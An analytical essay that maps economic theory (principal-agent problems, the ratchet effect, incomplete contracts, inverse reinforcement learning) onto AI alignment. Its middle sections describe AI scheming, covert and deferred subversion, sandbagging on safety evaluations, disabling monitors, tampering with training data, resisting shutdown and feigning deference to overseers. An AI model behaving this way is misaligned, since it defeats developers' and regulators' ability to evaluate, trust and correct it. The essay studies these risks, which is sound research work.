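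Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019) used child monarchs to argue that Hanson's conclusion depends on institutions or rivals that stop agents from abusing their power, which economists can often take for granted but kings could not. Edward V of England was deposed and probably killed by his protector, Richard III, and Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. A commenter objected that a list of deposed children proves little unless advisers deposed children more often than adults. That is a fair objection to using the list as evidence about gaps in intelligence, but it doesn't affect the point about institutions, because the gold-mine contract works only if the worker can't run off with the gold.

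Some contracts hold without a court because both sides would rather keep their word and continue the relationship than break it and end the relationship. Halac (2012) describes these as self-enforcing. In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the agency literature and questioned economists about the dispute. They doubted that self-enforcing contracts would help in the worst cases, because an AI system that the police and army couldn't restrain would have little to gain from continuing to cooperate with people. They also argued that if people couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems, people would soon notice and stop using the systems. That doesn't follow, because a system might keep its agreements only while people could enforce them.

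Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature neither contradicts Christiano's scenario nor gives it much support. Christiano told them he expected ordinary agency rents. He compared the situation to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms but also gives them a competitor they might come into conflict with. Agency models can estimate the size of a rent but don't cover what an agent later does with it.

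They found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. One reader pointed out that they hadn't described how they searched, so nobody could repeat the search or check it for gaps. Still, they had asked several contract theorists, and the economist Takuro Yamashita told them that such models are rare because economists don't usually need them for the questions they study. Hanson's claim that nobody has found smarter agents to be worse is therefore weak evidence, since hardly anyone has looked.

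The modest losses also deserve less weight because they follow partly from the assumptions. One of Hanson's commenters pointed out that a rational principal can always decline to delegate, so delegating can't leave her worse off. In the gold mine, the employer predicts how the worker will respond to any contract, so she never accepts one that leaves her with less than the 1,000 she can expect from a flat wage.

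Suppose instead that the worker has an option she hasn't thought of. He can pull out the mine's supports, which is certain to uncover gold but ruins a mine worth 50,000. If this costs him 5, he gains 25, compared with 10 from honest work. The contract that was best when she understood his options now pays him to destroy the mine. He is only 15 better off than if he had worked honestly, so her loss is almost unrelated to the size of his rent.

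Carlier and Davidson asked the microeconomist Daniel Garrett about a similar case, in which a designer rewards an AI system for removing carbon dioxide and doesn't realise that one way of doing so would kill everyone. Garrett said that such a model is easy to write, and that economists may have paid it little attention because the result follows so immediately. He added that the literature should not be read as showing that incentives "with perverse outcomes cannot happen". The uncertainty is about which harmful actions designers will overlook, and a model can't settle that because its author has to choose which actions to include.

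Hanson replied that ordinary agency relations must also involve plenty of unawareness, and that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions also follow directly from its assumptions. He denied calling the literature strong evidence and said he had only placed the burden of argument on those who think AI is different. This more modest position is reasonable, and Christiano's answer about bounded principals partly meets that burden. But nobody in the exchange produced the concrete model Hanson had asked for.

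### Is scheming just an agency problem?

Alignment researchers worry particularly about systems that hide their aims. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define scheming as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". A scheming system has different objectives from those its developers intended, conceals its objectives, and makes multi-step plans to achieve them. Earlier writers used the word only for systems that deceive their developers during training, but Balesni and colleagues also include systems that begin to scheme later, for example because of something they encounter while in use.

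Rauba and colleagues argue that microeconomists already have the concepts for this. They focus mainly on systems in which one language model assigns subtasks to others and combines the results. The supervising model can't interpret the others' internal calculations, and it can't read everything they have read because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. If the others also have aims of their own, this is a principal-agent problem. Rauba and colleagues conclude that scheming is a rational response to imperfect monitoring when an agent has a conflicting goal, private information and some awareness of when people are overseeing it.

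They classify "covert subversion" as moral hazard. The term means acting against the principal now while hiding it, as an AI system might if it quietly disabled a monitoring program. "Deferred subversion" means behaving well to win trust or autonomy and misusing it later. They classify this as adverse selection, because the system hides what type of agent it is. They call both new labels "unnecessary".

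The classification matters because the remedies differ. Closer monitoring and payment by results address hidden actions, whereas an employer worried about hidden types needs a way to tell candidates apart before hiring them. A developer who watches a deployed system closely may learn nothing about its aims if it is waiting for a better opportunity to pursue them.

Moral hazard, however, covers only half of the definition of scheming. The employer in the gold mine knows that the worker wants money and rest, but she can't see what he does. A scheming system also hides what it wants, so covert subversion combines a hidden action with a hidden type.

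Economists distinguish adverse selection from moral hazard by whether the concealment comes before or after the contract, but Rauba and colleagues concede that "contract" is ill-defined for an AI system. They suggest treating public release as the contract. A system that hides its aims before release would then be a case of adverse selection, and one that withholds information afterwards would be a case of moral hazard.

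But Balesni and colleagues list several harms that could happen inside the company, such as a system tampering with its successor's training data. That is a hidden action before the supposed contract. One could instead treat every assignment as a separate contract, but then the same behaviour can involve both hidden action and hidden type. A system that secretly skips some checks on Monday has committed moral hazard, and has also concealed its type from whoever assigns its work on Tuesday. Incomplete contracts, which leave some situations uncovered, raise further problems.

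Deferred subversion also includes a period of good behaviour that adverse selection does not explain. A dishonest car seller makes one sale, and the theory gives him no reason to spend two years being helpful first. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models this behaviour more directly. One party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and the other can show that it is reliable only through its actions. The second party therefore benefits from building a reputation by supplying accurate and valuable information. The paper also describes when that party benefits from exploiting its reputation. An enemy has a reason to act like a friend as long as doing so increases its later opportunities.

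A small calculation shows why this is hard to guard against. Suppose a developer thinks it 80% likely that a system has the intended aims, and that such a system always behaves well in tests. If a system with other aims would behave well in only half of them, five good results in a row raise the 80% to about 99%, because

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × (1/2)⁵) ≈ 0.992.

If a system with other aims would also behave well every time, the figure is still 80% after a thousand good results, because good results are evidence against scheming only to the extent that a schemer would be less likely to produce them.

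Sobel's model fits deferred subversion better than the car market does because it includes uncertain motives, a period of good behaviour and a betrayal. It also doesn't need a binding contract, which avoids the question of what would count as one for an AI system. There is a related literature on remedies. One remedy, studied by the economist Joel Watson, is to start small, trusting a partner with little at first and more over time, in the hope that a bad partner will reveal himself while the stakes are low. This works best on impatient partners, because a patient schemer that can tell small stakes from large ones will wait.

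Agents also don't have to be either friends or enemies. Harry Pei studied sellers who would all gain by betraying their buyers' trust but who differ in the cost of making an effort. This may be closer to the situation developers face, since they have no strong reason to assume that a system is either wholly loyal or wholly hostile.

Deferred subversion therefore has an old counterpart, but not the one Rauba and colleagues propose. Their claim that the labels are unnecessary is too strong, because "adverse selection" doesn't distinguish a one-off deception from a long campaign. "Cashing in on a reputation" would make that distinction, and it is at least as clear as "deferred subversion".

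Some of the remainder comes from developers' ability to copy an AI system, run it many times and erase its memory between runs, which employers can't do to a person. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, modelled a principal who can't pay, punish or restrict an AI system of unknown alignment, but can leave it unsure whether a task is real or a test. They found that this uncertainty can both expose misaligned systems and improve their behaviour, because a system that knows when it is being tested will behave well then and do as it likes afterwards. Rauba and colleagues likewise had to add awareness of oversight as a condition for scheming, which economists seldom need to state because workers know they are employed.

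### Sandbagging and the ratchet effect

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) notes that either the developer or the AI system may be responsible. A developer might want its model to look weak because governments may restrict models with dangerous abilities, and an AI system might underperform to further goals of its own. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which optimal rational agents sandbag.

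Scholars of Soviet planning knew of a similar problem in the 1950s. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* explains that planners raised a factory's future targets if it met or exceeded the current one, so managers had a reason to hold back. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) modeled the problem formally, with the enterprise weighing the reward for doing better now against the harder targets that will follow.

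Suppose a factory can make 120 units a year and its target is 100. The manager earns a bonus of 1 for each unit above the target, and making each unit above 100 takes effort he values at 0.3. If he beats the target, next year's target rises to the amount he made. If he makes 120 units in both years, he earns 20 in the first year and nothing in the second, because the target is then 120. Subtracting 6 a year for the extra effort leaves him with 8. If he makes 100 units in the first year and 120 in the second, he earns the same 20 but makes the extra effort only once, which leaves him with 14. So he hides what the factory can do in the first year, and the planner loses 20 units.

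If the planner promised to leave the target at 100, the manager would make 120 units in both years and come out 28 ahead. The promise is hard to believe, because the planner will want to raise the target once he has seen the factory make 120 units. Laffont and Tirole (1988) analysed this lack of commitment, in which one party can use whatever the other has revealed.

Sandbagging has the same structure, since a good result today brings worse terms tomorrow and the party with the ability therefore conceals it. This concealment involves both hidden type and hidden action, because the manager hides his factory's capacity (a type) by holding back effort (an action). *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) models the ratchet effect as a problem of hidden information, so a researcher who looked for sandbagging only under moral hazard would miss a closely related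 literature.

The planner wants more output and loses some of it when the manager holds back, whereas a safety evaluator wants to know whether a system is dangerous. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a system whose hacking abilities pose a very high risk but which underperforms and is rated medium risk. The planner's best remedy is to try to commit himself to ignoring what he learns. The evaluator can't use this remedy, because a regulator who promised never to restrict a model over its test results would have no reason to run the tests.

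Competition is another remedy. Charness and colleagues found substantial ratchet effects in experiments without competition, and competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. Competition might help when the person in charge wants good performance and can choose among several AI systems. It is less promising in a safety test, where the most capable system may face the most restrictions. Copies of a single model may also compete poorly with each other, because they share whatever aims led the first one to underperform.

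The ratchet effect is hard to measure even in people. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) studied senior managers and executives in *The Ratchet Effect* and warn that earlier researchers' tests can detect the effect where there is none. Evaluators of AI systems face a similar risk, since a poor score may reflect a lack of ability or a badly worded question rather than a decision to hold back.

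Economists at least know roughly why a factory manager holds back. Chen and colleagues note that most models of delegation assume everyone knows the agent's preferences, whereas an AI system's preferences and abilities may both be in doubt. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) begins to adapt the economic theory of designing rules and rewards to such agents.

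## Incomplete contracts and misspecified rewards

The contract with the worker who pulled out the mine's supports did not mention the supports, so economists would call it incomplete. A complete contract is an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, so that the agent always gains most by doing what the principal wants.

In practice nobody manages to write a complete contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a buyer who agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The agreement looks complete, but neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

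Often the parties fail to think of such events. Even when they do, writing everything down is expensive, since twenty yes-or-no circumstances can combine in over a million ways. Other facts are useless in a contract because no court can verify them. A restaurant owner may see that her cook has grown careless but be unable to prove it. People also leave some gaps on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate once they know more or trust a judge to settle things later.

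Someone must have the authority to decide whatever a contract leaves open. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that this authority comes with owning the assets, so it matters who owns them. Suppose a baker could spend 40 on developing a new bread that would bring in 60, and a salesman could spend 10 on finding customers who would bring in 15. Neither can describe this work precisely enough for a contract, and both need the same oven. Whoever owns the oven can replace the other person, and so keeps the whole return on their own work. The other has to bargain for the oven after doing the work, and gets half the return on it.

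If the baker owns the oven, she gains 20, and the salesman does nothing because he would get back only 7.5 for spending 10. If the salesman owns it, he gains 5, and the baker does nothing because she would get back only 30 for spending 40. The baker should therefore own the oven. In general, ownership should go to the party whose uncontracted decisions matter more to the joint profit. Hart and John Moore extended the theory to many people and many assets in 1990 and showed, for example, that assets that are useless without each other should have a single owner.

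### From contracts to reward functions

Hadfield-Menell is a computer scientist and Hadfield a scholar of law and economics. Their article is a bridging paper, which maps an alignment problem onto the concepts and results of an established field. In this one, the reward function takes the place of the contract. OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle around the point-scoring targets without finishing the race. Its designers, like the buyer of the peas, had specified what they wanted only for the circumstances they had thought of. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the causes of incomplete contracts to those of misspecified rewards one by one.

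| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
|---|---|
| People can't foresee every circumstance | Designers can't either, so harmful side effects occur |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering is costly |
| Courts can't verify some facts | Nobody knows how to make a system learn some rewards |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a judge to fill gaps | Designers expect a third party to fill gaps |
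| One side withholds information | Designers withhold information from the system, or the system tries to preserve its reward |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should look for the best incomplete reward function, as economists look for the best incomplete contract. The analogy is weaker in the lower rows of the table. They don't identify the third party who would fill the gaps in a reward function, and they concede that designers and machines don't bargain over rewards as people bargain over contracts.

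### The results they import

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply some results from economics to existing AI systems, which may score well at the expense of what people want. One is the multitask result, which they brought to AI eight years before Wang and Huang built a model on it. Another is Grossman and Hart's result that if an agent's decisions matter most, the best solution may be to sell the agent the firm, so that it bears all the consequences. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that the equivalent for an AI system is to give it the true human utility function. They suggest that a system which labels photographs on a social network might also earn rewards for the network's size, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. These wider measures would probably have registered the harm when Google's software labelled black people as gorillas.

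This is the weakest of the ideas they borrow. Grossman and Hart compare owners who already want profit, and ownership directs that motive towards the right asset. An AI system has no such motive until somebody trains it, so selling it the firm means writing down the true objective, which the designer already couldn't do. Advertising revenue is also a proxy, and a system could raise it in ways that users would hate.

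Other results concern future systems that might resist shutdown or manipulate people, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call these applications more speculative. One comes from Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguished the right to decide from the ability to decide in practice. An agent who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate a problem, so a boss may do better by staying uninformed, which makes her promise not to interfere believable. Models of AI systems under human control usually had the system predict interventions from people's past behaviour. If Aghion and Tirole are right, the system's beliefs about what people know should matter too. It might then have a reason to withhold information, and keeping overseers well informed might reduce its performance.

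Michael Spence's theory of signalling suggests a test of alignment. A warranty costs more to offer on a bad car than on a good one, so offering one is a sign of quality. Similarly, a misaligned system loses more than an aligned one by letting a human choose the action, so willingness to ask for human input might be a sign of alignment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a system could exploit a simple count of its questions. If it disagrees with its designers about 2 decisions in 100, it can ask about the other 98 and look very deferential.

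They also draw on the theory of renegotiation. An employer who wants to change a contract may have to pay the worker to agree, and the old contract sets the terms on which they bargain. The designer of a system powerful enough to resist a new reward function would be in a similar position, and so should choose the original reward with later changes in mind.

### The robot and the vase

In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues described a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone later puts a vase of water in its usual path, the robot knocks it over because its reward covers only boxes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine hiring a person on the same terms, paid by the box under a contract that doesn't mention vases. She walks around the vase because, they argue, courts and custom add implied terms to her contract. If she breaks it, she may have to pay for it, lose her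 job or feel ashamed.

A designer could add a penalty for disturbing the room, but sometimes that would be wrong. The boxes may contain equipment that injured patients urgently need, so that nobody would mind a broken vase. Or the vase may be sacred to those same patients, who believe that breaking it will make the gods angry and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that building in one community's values is as impossible as writing a complete contract, so they want a system that can predict which actions the people around it would judge wrongful, and that counts those judgments against an action. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need this kind of outside support.

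The proposal requires a system to know the norms and give them weight. Language models have made progress on knowing them, since they absorb many signals about norms from their training text, although Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) note in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* that the models predominantly reflect Western values. Giving norms the right weight is harder. A worker who avoids only what people will punish has no reason to spare the vase when nobody is looking. The penalty for breaking a norm must therefore depend on what people would think if they knew, and a designer can train that only on judgments from people who do know. Even then, the system's prediction of those judgments is another proxy, so optimisation can exploit its errors too.

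### Agency law and AI that obeys the law

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield drew on contract law. In *Governing AI Agents* (*Notre Dame Law Review*, 2026), Kolt adds agency law, which governs people who act for others, such as lawyers and company directors. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI system to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which website to use, what to sell or how to advertise it.

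The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* summarises the American legal rules for a human in this position. The agent must interpret instructions reasonably in light of what the principal wants, tell her material facts and act loyally for her benefit. Like the implied term about the vase, the duty of loyalty fills gaps, so the principal doesn't have to list everything the agent mustn't do. An agent may also appoint a subagent if they reasonably believe that the principal consents, or in an emergency when they can't reach her. The *Restatement* does not count computer programs as agents, so Kolt uses the doctrine to analyse the problem and doesn't claim that it binds software.

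Kolt then explains why the usual remedies may fail:

- **Incentives.** Bonuses and fines work on people who want money. An AI system doesn't necessarily want any, and a designer who made it want money would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to control. Many failures also come from incompetence, which incentives don't cure.
- **Monitoring.** People can't easily follow systems that act at superhuman speed and scale, and AI monitors may fail in the same ways as the systems they watch. Kolt grants that AI systems can automatically record their activities.
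- **Enforcement.** Shutting a system down may be costly, and a capable system might resist. Prison and disgrace are not obviously threats to it.

Kolt remarks that translating the duty of loyalty for AI agents is, on some level, the alignment problem itself. Agency law can therefore contribute only so much. It describes the behaviour people want in useful detail, but it relies on agents who can understand a duty and have some reason to fear breaching it.

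A related proposal is to build AI systems that obey the law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, are concerned about AI agents that can act in ways that would be illegal for a person. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that officials should not entrust such agents with government power until they have verified that the agents will obey the law even when instructed not to. In a survey of this work, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe law as a lower bound on good behaviour. For example, a system that markets a product would not commit fraud, whether or not fraud law applies to software. They also suggest using the methods judges use to interpret vague statutes, suitably adapted, to interpret the vague principles that companies write for their models. Their main argument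 for using law is that, in a democracy, it comes from a public and accountable process, whereas companies write their own principles.

A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, a forum post that introduced the idea of law-following AI, objected that an AI system that follows human preferences will obey any law that is a good idea in all circumstances. But this assumes somebody has already built a system that reliably follows human preferences, and it doesn't address a user who wants to commit a crime.

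But law has gaps too. Kolt and colleagues note that concepts such as criminal intent may not suit AI systems, and that it is often unclear which country's law should apply. They suggest that a system could work out the jurisdiction for each decision and consult an up-to-date database of that jurisdiction's laws. This is closer to what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted than a fixed list of rules would be, because the system would get its norms from an outside source. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the further problem that AI systems may come to help make and enforce the laws they are supposed to follow.

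### Where the analogy holds

A contract requires two parties who agree to it. Stanczak and colleagues, who include Hadfield, define a contract as a pair (*a*, *r*), an action and a reward function. They say that a user implicitly proposes a contract by typing a prompt, and that the language model implicitly accepts or rejects it, where rejection means failing to converge on the desired output. On this definition, "acceptance" just means producing the desired output. The timing is also odd, because the developer applied the rewards during training, before the user typed anything.

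An employer must offer a worker at least as much as the worker could get elsewhere, because the worker can turn down the job. A developer doesn't have to offer an AI system anything, so results about how people divide a gain, including Grossman and Hart's, don't apply unless the system can withhold its work to get something in return.

A human agent also arrives with interests of his own. The gold miner wanted money and rest before the employer hired him, and the bonus only gave him a reason to work. He goes back to shirking when the bonus stops. Training changes the system itself, so when training stops, the system keeps the behaviour that the reward produced. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognise that an AI system and its designer seem at first to share a goal, but they argue that a conflict appears as soon as the stated reward differs from the intended one. This assumes that the system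 pursues its stated reward. However, training only favours behaviour that scored well, and a system might behave that way for some other reason. A child's upbringing is probably a better parallel than a contract, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield move towards it when they cite research on how small children learn social rules.

If the farmer and the buyer disagree about rotten peas, a judge can ask what they meant, but a training program calculates the reward exactly as the developer wrote it. Unlike the buyer, however, the developer can put vases in the training room and start again. A gap in a reward function therefore does less harm than a gap in a contract if testing reveals it, and possibly much more if testing doesn't.

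These differences don't affect the upper rows of the table. Designers can't foresee everything, and specifying everything would take too much work, whether or not the system consents or has interests of its own. The argument that misspecification is normal therefore still holds, but the imported theorems must be applied more carefully. The multitask result carries over best, because it depends on what the designer can measure and requires only a system that responds to its score.

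### What the mapping has produced

So far the mapping has led to more proposals than results. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield report no experiments, and Stanczak and colleagues deliberately leave out technical details. Researchers have compiled datasets of social norms, but Stanczak and colleagues say that the effect of these norms on alignment remains underexplored. They also classify constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, as a form of contractual alignment, but this label does not change the method.

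The comparison with incomplete contracts is most useful for changing how designers see their job. If gaps in a reward function are normal, designers have to do more than write a better function. They also have to decide what the system should do when it reaches a gap, such as asking a person. This idea wasn't entirely new to AI research in 2018, because Hadfield-Menell and other colleagues had already studied systems that are uncertain about their true objective and therefore have a reason to accept human input. Agency law makes the idea more specific by listing occasions when an agent should ask, disclose or refrain from delegating, and a developer could write a test for each.

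Stanczak and colleagues warn against taking the contract metaphor too literally. Treating alignment as a contract to complete suggests a simple agreement between a designer and a model, and leaves out other people the model affects. They would rather have the public help decide what the models should optimise for. Kolt makes a similar point about systems that serve only their users, and finds a partial precedent in trust law, which can require a trustee to deal impartially with beneficiaries whose interests conflict.

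## Inferring what people want: econometrics, choice models and reward learning

A designer who can't write down everything people want can try to infer it from what they do. Machine-learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that scores well on a given reward function, while the inverse problem is to find a reward function that would explain given behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and suggested using it to teach a machine a skill by example and to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is pursuing.

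Economists had made similar inferences since at least 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed the theory of revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first, and it would be inconsistent of her to buy the second when she could afford the first. The resemblance is loose, because Samuelson hoped to do without utility, whereas Ng and Russell wanted to recover something very like it. In control engineering, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 when a given control rule is optimal for some cost function. Engineers call this inverse optimal control, and *An Invitation to Imitation*, a set of notes on teaching machines by demonstration, prefers that name because it is older and more widely used.

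John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines is a much closer precedent. Harold Zurcher managed a fleet of buses in Madison, Wisconsin, and the course notes *Rust (1987) Part 1* explain that he decided every month, for each bus, whether to keep the engine or pay a large sum to replace it. Rust was doing inverse reinforcement learning, thirteen years before Ng and Russell's paper, when he looked for the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions sensible given their effect on later months.

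### One formula, two explanations

Zurcher did not always make the same decision at the same mileage, so Rust assumed that Zurcher could also see things about each bus that weren't in the records. The model represents this information as a private extra reward for each action, which varies randomly from month to month according to a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Economists call these logit dynamic discrete choice models.

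Brian Ziebart and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University started from a different principle in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that it is often easier to demonstrate good behaviour than to tune a system until it behaves well. Many policies will match a demonstration on average, for example by covering the same distance on main roads. Their method chooses the most random of these, so as to assume nothing that the demonstrations don't support. In effect, it gives the demonstrator a bonus for unpredictability, equal to the entropy of her choices, −Σ π(*a* | *s*) log π(*a* | *s*). This is zero when she is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely.

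Both assumptions lead to the same equations. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing well afterwards, and let *V*(*s*) be the value of being in state *s*. Then

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γE[*V*(*s*′)]
*V*(*s*) = log Σₐ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*)
π(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)),

where *s*′ is the next state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact conditions. The private rewards must be independent, with a mean of zero and a scale of 1, and the entropy bonus must have a weight of 1. Any reward function then produces the same pattern of behaviour in both models, so no record of states and actions can show which explanation is right.

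Suppose that for a bus with a certain mileage, keeping the engine has a *Q* of −1 and replacing it has a *Q* of −3. Then *V* is log(*e*⁻¹ + *e*⁻³), or −0.87, and Zurcher keeps the engine with probability exp(−1 + 0.87), or 88%. The average *Q* of his choices is 0.88 × (−1) + 0.12 × (−3) = −1.24. This is 0.37 below *V*, and the entropy of an 88–12 choice is also 0.37.

Economists interpret this 0.37 as what Zurcher gains by acting on things only he can see, such as an oil leak. In the maximum-entropy model, it is his bonus for being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust (2026) remark in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it isn't clear why anyone would care about such a bonus. The difference would matter to somebody building a machine to do Zurcher's job. If he had good private reasons for replacing 12% of these engines, a machine that replaced 12% of them at random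 would match his replacement rate but lose the benefit of acting on those reasons.

### When each side noticed the other

Ziebart's group published its first maximum-entropy method in 2008 and a revised one in 2010. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel-choice research, credits Mai and Jaillet with showing the equivalence in 2020, though somebody may well have noticed it earlier. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi et al., 2021) still reported "previously unknown connections" between the two fields' methods, and used them to explain why some algorithms are faster than others.

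Economists and statisticians have since moved towards machine learning. O’Briant's *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) connects Rust's estimation method to two of the earliest inverse reinforcement learning algorithms. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain's *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) sets the entropy weight to 1 because that makes the two models equivalent. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) treats the two models together as one fitting problem. Rust co-wrote the 2026 survey, which mentions that another group independently derived the same choice formula from Gumbel shocks in 2024, 37 years after his paper.

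The course notes *RL vs IRL; McFadden’s Binary Choice* call maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning a rediscovery of Rust's algorithm. This is mostly right as a description of the procedure. Both methods guess a reward function, solve for *V*, compare the predicted behaviour with the recorded behaviour, adjust the guess and repeat. However, the 2008 version maximised the randomness of whole journeys, including randomness in the environment, and Rawat and Rust explain that this biased it towards risky actions. It therefore matches Rust's model only where each action has a single possible outcome. The 2010 version removed the bias and matches his model more generally.

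Noticing the match sooner would have helped, because solving for *V* after every guess is slow. In 1993 the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to avoid most of this work by first estimating from the data how often people take each action in each state.

### Behaviour does not fix the reward

Even perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour leaves their reward function uncertain, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. It is severe in their setting, where the person always takes a best action, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the observation to a 1998 paper by Russell.

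Economists call this the identification problem. In the logit model, a reward of zero everywhere no longer explains all behaviour, because it predicts that people choose completely at random. Some ambiguity remains, though. With ten states and three actions, there are thirty rewards to find. The three choice probabilities in each state must add up to one, so behaviour supplies only twenty independent numbers, one too few for each state. Hotz and Miller, Rust and others had established this kind of result by the mid-1990s.

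The missing numbers have a definite form. Choose any function *h* that assigns a number to each state, and the reward

*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γE[*h*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*)

produces exactly the same behaviour as *R*. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published this formula in 1999 while working on a different question, which was how to add hints to a reward function without changing the best policy. A designer can be glad that the hints are harmless, but for the same reason an observer can't tell whether they are there.

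Suppose a commuter takes the train on 73% of days and the bus on the rest, and both go to her office. One explanation is that the train ride is worth 2 to her, the bus ride 1 and a day at the office 0. Another is that she loves travelling and hates her job, so the train is worth 7, the bus 6 and the office −5. Ignoring discounting, the totals are 2 for the train and 1 for the bus in both cases, and the logit formula gives 73% for the train. Then the bus company reroutes the bus to the beach, where a day is worth 0 under both explanations. The first explanation still predicts the train on 73% of days. The second predicts the bus on 98%, because the totals are now 2 for the train and 6 for the bus.

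This matters for alignment because people want to use the inferred reward in situations they haven't observed. Philosophers also question whether people's choices show what is good for them, and that question would remain even if the reward were known exactly.

Economists usually deal with the problem by assuming that one action in each state has a known reward. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) assumed that people who stop reading a serialised story get nothing further from it. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when conditions change.

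AI researchers have tried restricting the form of the reward. In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. A policy trained only to imitate failed completely, while a robot trained on the inferred reward learned a new way to crawl. But their proof that the method finds the right reward assumes that each action has a predictable outcome and that rewards depend only on the state. Watching people in more than one environment requires less guesswork. Cao and colleagues proved that behavior in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. Watching the commuter for a few weeks after the route change would show which explanation is right.

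### From comparing weights to training chatbots

Engineers who train chatbots usually infer rewards from people's judgments instead of their everyday behaviour. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that when people compare two things, each makes an impression that varies at random, and they choose the one that happens to impress them more. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that most reward models use. If *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of two answers, the probability that somebody prefers A is

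P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

If 75% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the odds are three to one, so the gap between their scores is ln 3, or about 1.10. If 75% also prefer B to a third answer, C, the gap between A and C must be 2 ln 3, and the model predicts that 90% will prefer A to C. Asking people to choose between A and C therefore tests whether the model is right about them.

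The formula is Rust's choice rule for someone who has two options and needn't think about the future, and Gumbel noise also produces it. Economists know it from Daniel McFadden, Rust's doctoral adviser, who extended this kind of analysis to choices among many options in the 1970s. Alignment researchers have generally credited Bradley and Terry, so they borrowed the formula rather than reinventing it, but they were slower to take up what other fields knew about its weaknesses.

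### Red buses, blue buses and duplicate answers

The logit formula assumes that adding an option never changes the ratio between the shares of people choosing two others. This fails when the new option is nearly a copy of an old one. In transport economists' standard example, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints some of its buses blue. Nobody cares about the colour, so half the commuters should still drive. But the car, the red bus and the blue bus now have equal scores, so the formula predicts that a third of commuters will choose each.

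A language model can produce the same answer in dozens of wordings, so near-copies are common in its training data. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) use a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda to explain how these copies distort a reward model. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen rival. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda scores.

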